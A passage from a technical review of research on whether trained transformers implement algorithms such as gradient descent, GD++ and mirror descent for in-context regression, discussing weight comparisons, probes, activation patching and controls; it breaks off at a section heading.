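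Anwar and colleagues measured the gap between the transformer's prediction and that of least squares on the same altered prompt. When the attack altered inputs, the gap was clearly smaller if they had built the attack on least squares than if they had built it on the transformer. When the attack altered outputs, only the networks with 12 and 16 layers showed this difference, and the 16-layer network behaved unusually in every comparison. A network that approximates least squares but also has weak spots of its own would produce this asymmetry. Attacks on least squares would partly work on the network, while attacks on the network would exploit weak spots that least squares doesn't have. Anwar and colleagues also think that transformers probably have additional vulnerabilities.

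All the transfer tests share a limitation with the scaling test. The search looks only for the target value, so it can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. Two networks could run the same approximate algorithm on ordinary prompts and fail differently on extreme ones. Anwar and colleagues describe their analysis as non-mechanistic. They leave open whether the networks run one algorithm with different parameters or several algorithms, or whether the differences have some other cause.

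Networks trained on prompts with three altered pairs became much more robust to attacks on seven pairs. A gradient step and least squares are both linear in the prompt's outputs, so one extreme enough output can move their predictions almost anywhere. A network that resists such changes must compute something else, at least on those prompts.

Other researchers have found more agreement between seeds by examining the networks' internals. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that independently trained transformers share small groups of directions in their activations that are necessary and sufficient for a task. Its tasks include Markov chains and subject–verb agreement, but it doesn't cover the regression networks that Anwar and colleagues attacked. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) averaged the weights of linear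 transformers over ten training runs and found the same pattern as in a single run. Training has fewer alternatives with linear attention than with softmax layers, so different seeds could still lead to different predictors in large GPT-2-style networks.

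## Comparing learned weights with constructed weights

A construction gives a value for every weight, so researchers can train a network of the same shape and check whether its weights reach the constructed values. This is a more direct test than comparing predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues ran this test for linear attention, and their one-layer experiment is the best evidence that ordinary training finds a construction.

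### One linear attention layer

They trained a single attention head on prompts with ten noiseless pairs in ten dimensions. The query token held $x_\star$ and a zero in place of the output. They started from very small weights and used 2,048 new prompts at each training step. They compared the trained head with the constructed layer with $w_0=0$, whose only free parameter is the step size. They chose the step size by minimising the constructed layer's error on 10,000 prompts, without using the trained network.

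On new prompts, the two layers had the same error and made almost the same predictions. Comparing their weights is harder because different weights can compute the same function. In the two-weight layer, which predicts $pq\cdot wx_\star$, only the product $pq$ matters, so $p=q=1$ and $p=4$, $q=1/4$ implement the same gradient step. But averaging these two settings gives $p=2.5$ and $q=0.625$, whose product is 1.56, and the error rises from 0 to 0.32. Averaging $p=q=1$ with $p=q=-1$ gives a layer that always predicts zero.

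Different weight matrices in a full layer can also compute the same function, so Von Oswald and colleagues compared only the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $PW_V$. They divided the first product by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied the second by that mean. After this rescaling, the trained products looked the same as the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets entry by entry gave a layer with the same error as the trained and constructed layers.

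The two products have 242 entries, of which 121 affect the prediction. The rescaling and the step size account for two of these, so 119 entries could have differed from the construction. The other 121 of the 242 entries have no effect on the loss, and if they are close to zero, that is because the starting weights were small.

Two layers with somewhat different weights would also pass the averaging test, because a step size 10% too large raises the error on this task by only about 1%. The match between the matrices is stronger evidence.

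Von Oswald and colleagues also tested the layers on larger and smaller inputs and outputs, and on inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The trained layer did well or badly on the same tests as the gradient step. For example, on inputs twice as large as in training, a step tuned to the training range has about five times the error of always predicting zero. If the weights match, the layer's formula implies that the outputs match on all these prompts, so the tests mainly confirm the weight comparison.

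In another test, they repeatedly applied the trained layer, which they had trained for a single application. Both the trained layer and the gradient step soon diverged, because the best single step is too large to repeat. After they scaled both updates by 0.75, the two layers reduced the error in the same way over 50 applications.

These results average over five training runs. In a separate set of ten runs, the loss in some runs barely fell for a long time, then dropped suddenly. A layer with two heads trained quickly every time. Layers trained on a fixed set of 128 prompts did not align with gradient descent, while those trained on several thousand aligned almost perfectly.

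So for this layer, training does find the construction, up to rescaling. The theorems on training already left little room for any other outcome.

### Two layers with shared weights

The next network applied one trained layer twice. Early in training it resembled two steps of gradient descent, but its final error was lower than two steps could reach at the best step size. It matched GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs by replacing each $x_j$ with $(I-\gamma C)\,x_j$, where $C=\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$.

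The three-pair prompt shows why this helps. Its $C$ has eigenvalue 3 in the direction $(1,1)$ and eigenvalue 1 in the direction $(1,-1)$. A gradient step with $c=\eta/n$ multiplies the remaining error in these directions by $1-3c$ and $1-c$, respectively. If both layers must use the same $c$, the best choice for plain gradient descent is $c=1/2$. After two layers, a quarter of the error remains in each direction, and the weights are $(1.5,-0.75)$ instead of $(2,-1)$.

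GD++ with $c=1$ and $\gamma\approx0.14$ reaches $(2,-1)$ exactly. The first step removes the error along $(1,-1)$ and overshoots along $(1,1)$. The transformation then scales the inputs along $(1,1)$ by 0.58, so the second step has the right length in that direction. These values suit only this prompt, whereas a trained network has to use one $\gamma$ for all prompts.

For the shared layer, averaging the trained weights with the GD++ construction again left the error unchanged. The construction now has two fitted numbers, $\eta$ and $\gamma$, but von Oswald and colleagues also checked $\gamma$ independently. The transformation turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $C$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, and gradient descent converges faster when the eigenvalues are closer together. They therefore used the range of eigenvalues across 10,000 prompts to calculate which $\gamma$ should work best.

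In networks trained with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, $\gamma$ was 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029, slightly smaller than the calculated values. With 25 examples, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, a ratio of about 80, which a $\gamma$ of 0.099 reduces to about 16. The agreement between the trained and calculated values supports GD++ more than a good fit would, because the calculated values could have been far from the trained ones.

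The name GD++ is misleading because the method is much faster than gradient descent. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that, with suitable parameters, GD++ solves least squares to accuracy $\varepsilon$ in $O(\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\varepsilon))$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

Setting $\gamma=1/(3\lambda_{\max})$ in each layer shows where the two terms come from. Each layer then multiplies the largest eigenvalue by 4/9 and hardly changes the smallest, so $\kappa$ falls by more than half. Once all the eigenvalues are within a small fraction $\delta$ of the largest, the next layer reduces that fraction to about $0.75\,\delta^2$.

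Newton's method squares its relative error in the same way as GD++. A match with GD++ is therefore evidence against plain gradient descent and fits with the second-order convergence that *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* found in GPT-2 networks.

### Five separate layers

When each of five layers had its own weights, GD++ needed a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer, or ten fitted numbers. Its predictions then aligned almost perfectly with the trained network's, and both had errors close to zero. But averaging the learned and constructed weights now raised the loss, except for some seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues explain that the scales of different layers can compensate for each other, so their simple rescaling no longer accounts for all equivalent choices of weights. They left a better correction to future work.

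If averaging two networks' weights fails, that doesn't show that their algorithms differ. For example, a network that takes a gradient step with $c=1$ and then one with $c=1/3$ makes the same final predictions on every prompt as a network that takes those steps in the opposite order. Averaging their weights gives $c=2/3$ in both layers. On the three-pair prompt, each original network reaches the least-squares answer, but the averaged network has as much error along $(1,1)$ as if it had ignored the examples. The failure with five layers is therefore inconclusive, and the evidence for the mechanism claim about that network is still only its predictions.

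Those predictions matched less well far outside the training range. To keep training stable with more than two layers, von Oswald and colleagues clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 in both the trained network and the reference. Clipping limits the error of both on large inputs, which accounts for some of their agreement there.

### Softmax, layer normalisation and separate tokens

A single softmax head could not match the error of one gradient step, even after tuning. A network with two heads came closer, and its predictions aligned well with the gradient step, though less precisely than those of linear attention. The proposed correction was also present in its weights, as the key–query products of the two heads had off-diagonal entries of nearly equal size and opposite sign, which cancelled when added.

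Layer normalisation worsened the error and the alignment, but networks that used it did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training.

Experiments by von Oswald and colleagues support the claim that small softmax networks on this task approximate a gradient step when they have enough heads. They suggest that gradient-based learning can explain in-context learning in standard transformers too, which is a stronger claim than their experiments support.

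Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with $x$ and $y$ in separate tokens, as in most other work on the task. It reached the error of one gradient step but took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token but not to the others. This fits a first layer that copies each $y$ into the token of its $x$ and a second layer that takes the gradient step. They used softmax in the copying layer because they could not train the network with linear attention alone.

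| Network | Reference | Fitted numbers | Predictions | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | One gradient step | 1 | Almost identical | Match after rescaling |
| Two linear layers, shared weights | Two GD++ steps | 2 | Almost identical | Match after rescaling |
| Five linear layers, separate weights | Five GD++ steps | 10 | Almost identical near the training range | Averaging works only for some seeds |
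| One softmax layer, two heads | One gradient step | 1 | Good, less precise | Off-diagonal entries nearly cancel |
| Two layers, $x$ and $y$ in separate tokens | One gradient step | 1 | Same error | Not compared |

### When a fitted reference stops being a test

Only the predictions can be compared, and GD++ with ten fitted parameters can produce many kinds of predictions. Setting every $\gamma$ to zero gives plain gradient descent with any sequence of step sizes, and other settings give the second-order method. A match with the whole family therefore doesn't determine which of its members the network resembles. Ten fitted parameters wouldn't be a problem if the weights could be compared, because the weight products of five layers have 1,210 entries.

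Von Oswald and colleagues trained $\eta$ and $\gamma$ on the regression task, as they did the network, rather than fitting them to the network's outputs. This is better practice, but it doesn't help much when both models end with almost no error, because they then agree anyway.

In their experiment with sine curves, each prompt contained ten points from a sine wave with a random height and phase, and the network applied a feed-forward stage before a linear attention layer. The reference was the same network with its attention weights fixed to the gradient construction. Training adjusted the reference's other weights, about 13,000, from the same starting values as in the full network. The two networks learned almost the same functions. This is a fair test of the attention layer, since replacing it with a fixed gradient step barely changed the result. The experiment can't test the feed-forward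 stage in the same way, because the construction doesn't specify what that stage should learn.

A fitted reference can still be tested on anything the fit did not use, such as the calculated values of $\gamma$. Researchers could also fit the step sizes at one prompt length and check them at another.

Theory can also supply some of the values used in the comparison. In five-dimensional experiments, Ahn and colleagues compared trained linear transformers with preconditioned gradient descent, fixing the preconditioner at $\Sigma^{-1}$, as their analysis suggested, and tuning only the step size. They also checked one of their theorems against a three-layer network, whose learned matrices had the pattern of the stationary point they had analysed.

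*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) uses an even stricter criterion. It studies a linear attention layer that repeatedly updates its estimate of the regression weights, and it defines in advance which weight pairs $(V,W)$ count as gradient descent. A pair qualifies if a single step size $\eta>0$ makes the layer's update equal a gradient step on every dataset and at every iteration. Only the pairs $(-\eta I, I)$ satisfy this condition. The definition makes the distance between trained weights and gradient descent computable, with $\eta$ as the only free parameter.

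### One-slope regression: different runs, different solutions

In Hagiwara's first experiment, two of the ten runs clearly showed the proposed division, but the most accurate run was not one of them. Layer normalisation is the only operation in these networks that divides, so that run either used it in another way or approximated the division by multiplying. Hagiwara accepts that there may be several kinds of solution, and he found similar results without the penalty on the weights.

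His follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, uses a mask to keep the query out of the sums over the examples. With the mask, the construction no longer needs a long prompt, and the trained networks' errors fell roughly tenfold. But the correlation used to test for the proposed division still ranged from 0.22 to 0.99 across runs, and was again above 0.9 in two of ten. The table lists the six most accurate runs.

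| Run | Average squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.000090 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.000096 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.000101 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.000109 | 0.99 |

Hagiwara examined run 1 in detail. The first of the four entries in each token supplied nearly all of its output. He split this contribution into the part from the query's token and the part from the 50 example tokens, and fitted each part with a weighted sum of nine quantities and a constant. In the construction, the query's token supplies the whole prediction,

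$$\bar y+\frac{C_{xy}}{V}\,(x_\star-\bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the examples, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C_{xy}$ is their covariance with the outputs.

In the trained network, the query's token supplied the slope term with a coefficient of 1.003. The example tokens supplied most of $\bar y$, with a coefficient of 0.95, and about three quarters of the $\bar x$ term. Both contributions also contained terms that the construction lacks, such as $\bar y/V$, whose coefficients of 0.72 and −0.72 cancel in the sum.

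Hagiwara concludes that the network uses his construction, up to differences in representation, but this overstates the evidence. The mask prevents the example tokens from receiving any information about the query, so any accurate network of this kind must take its slope from the query's token, and the slope coefficient had to be close to 1. The remaining terms did not follow the construction, and Hagiwara chose some of the nine quantities because they improved the fit. With 1,000 prompts, overfitting is not a concern, but the result describes one network more than it tests the construction.

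The high correlation in run 1 is better evidence than accuracy because it directly concerns the proposed division. Accuracy alone would not have separated the candidates, since four steps of gradient descent on the slope, with the best of five step sizes, had an error of 0.000061, nearly the same as the network's 0.000058.

### Mirror descent for hidden mixtures

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) makes a more convincing comparison on a task with discrete tokens. Each new token depends on one of the last $m$ tokens, chosen at random with probabilities $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ for the different lags. These probabilities change from sequence to sequence, so the network has to estimate them in context. The matrix $\pi$, which gives the probability of each new token given the token it depends on, is the same for all sequences,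 so the network can store it in its weights.

Mirror descent is a relative of gradient descent for quantities that must stay positive and sum to one. It multiplies each probability by an exponential of its gradient and then rescales them all. One step from equal probabilities works as follows:

1. For each token in the sequence, compute how likely it is that each lag produced it. If $\pi$ gives the token a probability of 0.6 after the token one place back and 0.2 after the token two places back, the lags get the shares 0.75 and 0.25.
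2. Average these shares over the sequence.
3. Multiply the averages by a constant $\beta$, which sets the step size, and apply softmax. With averages of 0.7 and 0.3 and $\beta=5$, the estimates are 0.88 and 0.12.

D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a transformer with three softmax layers, one for each of these operations. They then trained three-layer networks from scratch, both standard ones without feed-forward stages and a variant that concatenates its layers' results instead of adding them. The trained networks' predictions were about as accurate as the construction's at every sequence length. On long sequences, one step of mirror descent is less accurate than the best possible predictor, and the trained networks fell short of that predictor in the same way. Their attention maps had the same structure as the construction's.

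The most specific evidence is in the first layer, whose attention matrix should hold the logarithm of $\pi$ according to the construction. D'Angelo and Flammarion applied softmax to the trained matrix, which removes constants that have no effect on attention, and the result closely matched $\pi$. The task defines $\pi$, so its values were not fitted to the network. The only tuned number in the reference was its step size.

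The match in the first two layers is also consistent with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for estimating hidden variables. It computes the same shares and averages in its first step, but would then use 0.7 and 0.3 as the new estimates. Mirror descent instead uses an exponential in the third step, which a softmax layer produces automatically when it takes the averages as its scores. So the architecture probably favours mirror descent over expectation–maximisation.

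For deeper networks, the evidence again covers only performance. A five-layer network was about as accurate as two steps of mirror descent, and occasionally more accurate, with some variation between three seeds. D'Angelo and Flammarion state that this is "a performance comparison, not a convergence or optimality claim", and they give no construction for several steps. Their conclusion that transformers solve the task "by implementing Mirror Descent" is well supported only for three layers.

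### Making the comparison fair

Before comparing learned weights with constructed weights, researchers should remove differences that don't affect the network's function. For one linear layer, multiplying out the matrices and fixing one scale is enough. Softmax layers allow constant shifts in the scores, networks with several heads allow the heads to swap places, and deeper networks allow changes in one layer to offset changes in another. If researchers don't know how to remove all of these differences, a mismatch in the weights is only weak evidence that the networks compute different functions.

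It also helps to measure how large a difference the test can detect. In the one-layer case, researchers could change the step size or add random values to the entries of the trained matrices, then report how large these changes can be before the averaged layer performs noticeably worse.

One matching run shows only that training can reach the construction. If five out of five runs match, a failure rate of up to 45% is still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. With thirty out of thirty, the limit is about 10%. The report should cover every run, including those that never learned the task, as Hagiwara's tables do. It is reasonable to study the best-matching run more closely if it is clear what share of runs resemble it.

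Researchers should write down the reference algorithm before they look at the trained weights, and list the numbers they will fit and the data they will use to fit them. If they then have to change the algorithm to match the network, as von Oswald and colleagues did when they moved from gradient descent to GD++, they should test the new version on newly trained networks.

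## Testing the intermediate quantities by intervention

More than one algorithm can match the predictions of a network with several layers, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to match the network's weights to a particular algorithm. A claim about how such a network works therefore needs evidence from probing or intervening on the numbers it computes between input and output.

In the one-dimensional example with the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, an intervention can distinguish two methods that otherwise give the same output. Suppose one layer of a network moves its estimate of $w$ from 1.2 to 1.5. The layer may be taking two gradient steps, each of which halves the distance to 1.6, or one Newton iteration, which squares the relative error. If the estimate entering the layer is 25% below the solution on every prompt, as it is here, the two methods always agree. But if a researcher overwrites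 the 1.2 with 1.0, two gradient steps give 1.45 and one Newton iteration gives 1.375.

### What Akyürek and colleagues read from the activations

Akyürek and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on four-dimensional regression, froze it, and trained probes to recover the moment vector $X^\top y$, which is the sum of the vectors $y_i x_i$, and the vector of least-squares weights. Their abstract mentions moment matrices, but they did not probe for the matrix $X^\top X$.

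Each layer had separate probes to predict the value after one pair, after two pairs, and so on. Each probe learned one fixed set of weights over the 80 prompt positions, averaged the activations with those weights, and passed the result to either a linear map or a small network with 512 hidden units. The position weights therefore also show where in the prompt the network stores each value.

The moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. Neither was readable at the input. The small network recovered both better than the linear map did, so the activations don't store them in the linear form that the constructions use. The value after $n$ pairs came mainly from the token holding $y_n$. Once four pairs had determined the weights, the value came about equally from all the later output tokens.

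As a control, they trained a second network on prompts in which every entry of $w$ was always 1, and then gave it prompts with random $w$. The probes did much worse on this network, so the probes weren't just solving the regression from whatever activations they received. But the second network could ignore the outputs $y_i$ during training, so nothing in training pushed it to preserve them. A network trained to use the outputs for some other purpose would be a stricter control.

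The order of the two quantities fits gradient descent, the exact ridge formula and the Newton method equally well, because all three use $X^\top y$ early and end at or near the least-squares weights. An estimate of the inverse of $X^\top X$ would have been more informative, because gradient descent never computes one. The readable weights are some evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' construction, in which no token holds a weight vector.

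### Why a readable quantity may be unused

Suppose two entries of an activation are $a_1=s+10e$ and $a_2=e$, where $s$ is the quantity of interest and $e$ is unrelated to it. The probe $a_1-10a_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. But moving the activation along the probe's direction, $(1,-10)$, mostly changes $a_2$. Changing $s$ moves the activation along $(1,0)$, which is nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction.

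In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared two probes for reading and steering the activations of a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The best predictor has to track the probability of each state, and the correct output for any set of these probabilities is known. A least-squares probe recovered the probabilities with a squared error of 0.000095, compared with 0.0040 for a ridge probe. But the ridge probe was better for steering. When they steered the activations towards new probabilities, the output error was 0.0020 with the ridge probe and 0.214 with the least-squares probe.

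Their explanation is a formula for the weight that a probe gives to each principal direction of the activations:

$$\frac{c}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

where $c$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\lambda$ the ridge penalty and $n$ the number of samples. With no penalty, a nearly constant direction with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 1. A direction with variance 4 and covariance 1 gets only 0.25. Setting $\lambda/n=1$ changes the two weights to 0.0001 and 0.2. In the experiment, the least-squares probe placed 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction with almost no variance. Testing the probe on new data doesn't necessarily reveal the problem, since the least-squares probe also predicted better than the ridge probe on held-out sequences.

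*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) found the same gap in networks that infer rules from examples. Steering along the probe directions had no effect. Steering along the directions in which the activations vary with the target changed the output, while random steering vectors of the same size did not.

Akyürek and colleagues' best probes were nonlinear, so they have no single direction along which to write a new value. Their experiment shows that the information is present, but an intervention would need another way to find where to change it.

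### Swapping the residuals

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations with the values from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The first run records the activations on the Eiffel Tower prompt, the second gives the normal answer to the Colosseum prompt, and the third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the first run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the relevant information.

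For gradient descent, a researcher can predict the exact number that should come out. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each example token holds its current residual, $y_i$ minus the current prediction. After one layer on the three-pair prompt, the residuals are $(1,-1,0)$ and the prediction for the query is 1. Take as the source a prompt with the same inputs and the outputs 0, 3 and 3, whose residuals after one layer are $(-1,1,0)$. Copying these into the example tokens of the original prompt, and leaving the query token alone, should change the next prediction from 2/3 to

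$$1+\tfrac13\big(1\cdot(-1)+2\cdot1+3\cdot0\big)=\tfrac43 .$$

The table gives the predictions after this and other changes, all made after the first layer.

| Change after layer 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0 |
| Residuals from the source | 1 | 4/3 | 14/9 | 2 |
| Residuals set to zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(2,2,-2)$ added to the residuals | 1 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0 |
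| Weight vector from the source, in a network that stores one | 5 | 4/3 | 8/9 | 0 |
| All activations from the source | 5 | 16/3 | 50/9 | 6 |

The weight-vector row is for a network like Bai and colleagues' ridge construction with no penalty, which stores its current weights and recalculates the residuals from the original outputs. It recovers from the swap because its later steps still fit the original examples. A network that stores only residuals has lost the original outputs and ends at a different answer. Both networks give 4/3 one layer after the swap, so telling them apart requires following the prediction for at least two layers.

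In a trained network, the researcher doesn't know the step sizes or where the residuals are. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fit the step size of each layer on unaltered prompts, and then fix it.
2. Use a separate set of prompts to find the directions that hold the residuals at each layer.
3. Calculate the predictions for the swapped prompts from the algorithm.
4. Swap the residuals on new prompts, and compare every later layer and the output with the calculation.

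If the network uses a causal mask, the calculation has to include it. For a network trained to shrink its inputs, as in GD++, the calculation also needs a fitted $\gamma$.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a successful test of this kind on language models that track a state through a series of moves. Writing a different state into the activations made the models apply the actual next move to that new state. The effect continued as the models generated further text, clearly on one task but only partly on another.

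### Swapping the inverse and the validation losses

In Akyürek and colleagues' exact ridge method, a researcher can intervene by swapping the running inverse. With a penalty of 1, it is $\mathrm{diag}(1/2,1/2)$ after the first two pairs. In a source prompt whose first input is $(2,0)$ instead of $(1,0)$, it is $\mathrm{diag}(1/5,1/2)$. If the researcher copies this second matrix into the original run before the network processes the third pair, the regression weights after that pair should be $(9/17,-3/17)$, and the prediction for the query should fall from 3/8 to 3/17.

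The matrix inverse in the ridge solution doesn't depend on the outputs, so replacing it with the one from a prompt that has the same inputs but different outputs should not change the network's prediction. A network that reaches the ridge solution by gradient descent doesn't compute this inverse, so a search for it should fail.

A simpler intervention would test the quantities that Akyürek and colleagues probed. Replacing the moment vector $(3,0)$ around layer 7 with $(3,6)$, the source prompt's value in the table, should change the least-squares weights around layer 12 from $(2,-1)$ to $(0,3)$. A positive result would show that the network uses the moment vector, but not whether it uses the exact formula or many steps of gradient descent.

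For algorithm selection, a researcher can swap the validation losses, 0.45 for ridge and 0.8 for lasso in the earlier example, and see whether the choice flips. They can also lower lasso's loss gradually. With a tolerance of 0.1, this should have no effect until the loss reaches 0.55. As the loss falls from 0.55 to 0.35, the answer should move linearly from 3/8 to 1, and it should stay at 1 below that.

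This test can also rule out the possibility that the network only adjusts a single ridge penalty. For this query, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ predicts $3\lambda/((1+\lambda)(3+\lambda))$, which is at most about 0.40, so no penalty produces the answer 1. After the swap, the network should also give lasso's prediction for other queries. For the query $(1,1)$, its answer should change from 3/4 to 1.

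### Controls

The simplest control writes a network's own activations back into it, which should leave the output unchanged. A second control should show that the intervention can change the output. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a check of this kind, planned in advance, which steered a language model towards a different answer at the point where it gives its answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so the paper draws no conclusion from its steering experiments, although the same method changed the next token at other positions in 20 of 400 cases. In a regression network, a suitable check is to overwrite the entry that holds the final prediction.

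If all of a layer's activations are replaced with those from a source prompt, the network must return the source prompt's answer, 16/3 after the second layer in the example, because later layers depend only on those activations. Getting that answer is therefore not evidence for any algorithm.

The row with $(2,2,-2)$ is a control specific to linear regression. Gradient descent uses the residuals only through $\sum_i r_i x_i$, and this sum is zero for $(2,2,-2)$ on the three inputs. A large change to the stored numbers should therefore have no effect on the prediction at any later layer. In a network that averages the outputs of nearby examples, the same change would usually alter the prediction.

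The replacement value also matters. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists as options values from another prompt, averages over several prompts, zeros, and values from a perturbed input. Zeros can be far from anything that occurs in a trained network, but zero residuals mean that the examples already fit, so the prediction should stop changing, as it does in the table. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that unnatural values can activate pathways that a network doesn't normally use, which is a reason to prefer values from real prompts.

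Researchers usually have to learn which directions to replace, and the training objective can inflate the measured effect of those directions (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). A common control uses random directions of the same number and size, but it is weak if the researcher chose the learned directions for their large effect. A fairer control applies the same search to a network with random weights, or to a quantity that the proposed algorithm doesn't use.

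### Interventions on trained networks so far

Few researchers have intervened on trained in-context regression networks, and no published experiment appears to have swapped the residuals, the inverse or the validation losses. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) came closest in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained a 16-layer network on noisy six-dimensional regression with only three hidden vectors, so it could store all three and infer which one applied to a prompt.

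In the middle layers, the activations were close to a mixture of three task vectors, one for each hidden vector, plus a part that depended on the current token. The mixing weights approximately followed the probability of each task given the examples. When Yan and colleagues replaced the mixture with a random one, the root mean square error between the network's output and the prediction for the new mixture was 1.1, compared with 2.8 without the intervention. Outputs on this task are typically about 2.5 in size, so the task vectors influence the prediction but don't fully control it. In the same experiment on Markov chains, assigning the task vectors to the wrong tasks made the steering fail.

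Yan and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant to learning a new function. Three common tasks made up 90% of the training prompts, and many rare tasks made up the rest. They removed directions from layers 9 to 12 and measured how much of the benefit from the examples the network lost.

| Directions removed | Loss on the common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | 84% | None |
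| Separate directions found by optimisation | 3% | 85% |
| Random directions | Not reported | 2% |

So the network handles new tasks through a different part of its activations. The result doesn't identify the algorithm used there, and Yan and colleagues write that it gives no mechanistic account of how the network generalises. The random directions are also an easy control to beat, since nobody optimised them.

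*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) tested whole blocks of layers. In its tasks, the outputs were a linear function of a fixed nonlinear transformation of the inputs. Probes recovered the transformed inputs most accurately in the lower layers, and recovered the ridge prediction with steadily increasing accuracy towards the top. The paper then isolated the upper layers and showed that they could do linear regression in context on their own. This supports a division into two stages, transformation and then regression, but doesn't distinguish gradient descent from other regression methods.

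Tests on related tasks have gone further. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 networks with about 4,000 parameters each to infer a hidden cause from its effects. Changing the networks' internal belief about the cause shifted their outputs as Bayes' rule predicts. By contrast, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, studied networks that decide between two distributions. They describe their evidence about the mechanism as correlational and leave interventions to future work.

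### Networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers can try an intervention test on a network whose algorithm they already know before applying it to a trained one. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs, such as ones that sort or count tokens, into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers. An analysis method that can't recover the program from the compiled network is unlikely to work on a trained one.

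RASP selects tokens by yes-or-no rules, so it is awkward for expressing attention weighted by $x_i\cdot x_\star$. For regression, the constructions themselves can serve as compiled networks. The residual test should succeed on von Oswald and colleagues' layers and fail on networks that apply the Newton method or the Sherman–Morrison formula.

These networks are too easy a test as they stand, because the residual has its own entry. A researcher can hide it by multiplying every activation by a random rotation and adjusting the weight matrices to undo the rotation when they read an activation. Without layer normalisation, the network's predictions stay exactly the same. If the search still finds the residuals, it can at least handle quantities spread over many entries.

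Training a compiled network further would make it more realistic, but its algorithm might change, just as accuracy changed in Saldyt and Kambhampati's experiments. To address this, Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced InterpBench in 2024, a collection of networks trained by gradient descent to follow a known algorithm. The training procedure swaps internal values and penalises outputs that differ from the algorithm's.

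### When several algorithms pass

A network can pass the test for more than one algorithm. For example, a layer might take two gradient steps of size $\alpha$ on the summed squared error, which always gives the same result as one step with the preconditioner $2\alpha I-\alpha^2X^\top X$. The two descriptions give the same output for any residuals a researcher writes into the layer's input, so only an intervention inside the layer could distinguish them.

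In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether a network's computation has only one valid explanation. They exhaustively searched very small networks that compute logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different subnetworks reproduced the output, and a single subnetwork often had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the internal activations under interventions. An explanation that passes every test may therefore be one of many.

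Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the explanation predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. This is reasonable for the two descriptions of the double gradient step, but less convincing for the choice between gradient descent and the Newton method, because those two methods predict different responses to the same change, such as the earlier 1.45 and 1.375.

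Another reply is to restrict how an algorithm can be matched to activations. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that with flexible enough nonlinear maps, even language models with random weights pass an interchange test perfectly on a task they can't do. Passing the test is more meaningful if the map is linear and fitted on separate prompts. But a linear map may miss quantities that the network stores nonlinearly, and Akyürek and colleagues' probes suggest that it stores the least-squares weights this way.

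Different networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, that transformers learn for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Both place the numbers around a circle. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles by multiplying sines and cosines. The Pizza averages the two points and uses the direction of the average, which can take little multiplication.

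On a twelve-hour clock, 4 + 5 and 1 + 8 both give 9. The Clock algorithm treats the two sums alike, but the Pizza algorithm does not. In the Pizza, the average of the points for 4 and 5 has length 0.97, while the average for 1 and 8 has length only 0.26, so the network is less confident about the second sum. Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width and attention strength could change which algorithm it learned, and that some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

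Gavin McCracken and colleagues replied in 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. By the same argument, gradient descent with stored residuals and gradient descent with stored weights would be one algorithm, although they respond differently to a swap. The right level of detail depends on the claim. Both versions fit the description "the network improves its fit by repeated gradient steps", but only the version with stored residuals fits "each example token holds its current residual".

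## Carrying a claim over to pretrained language models

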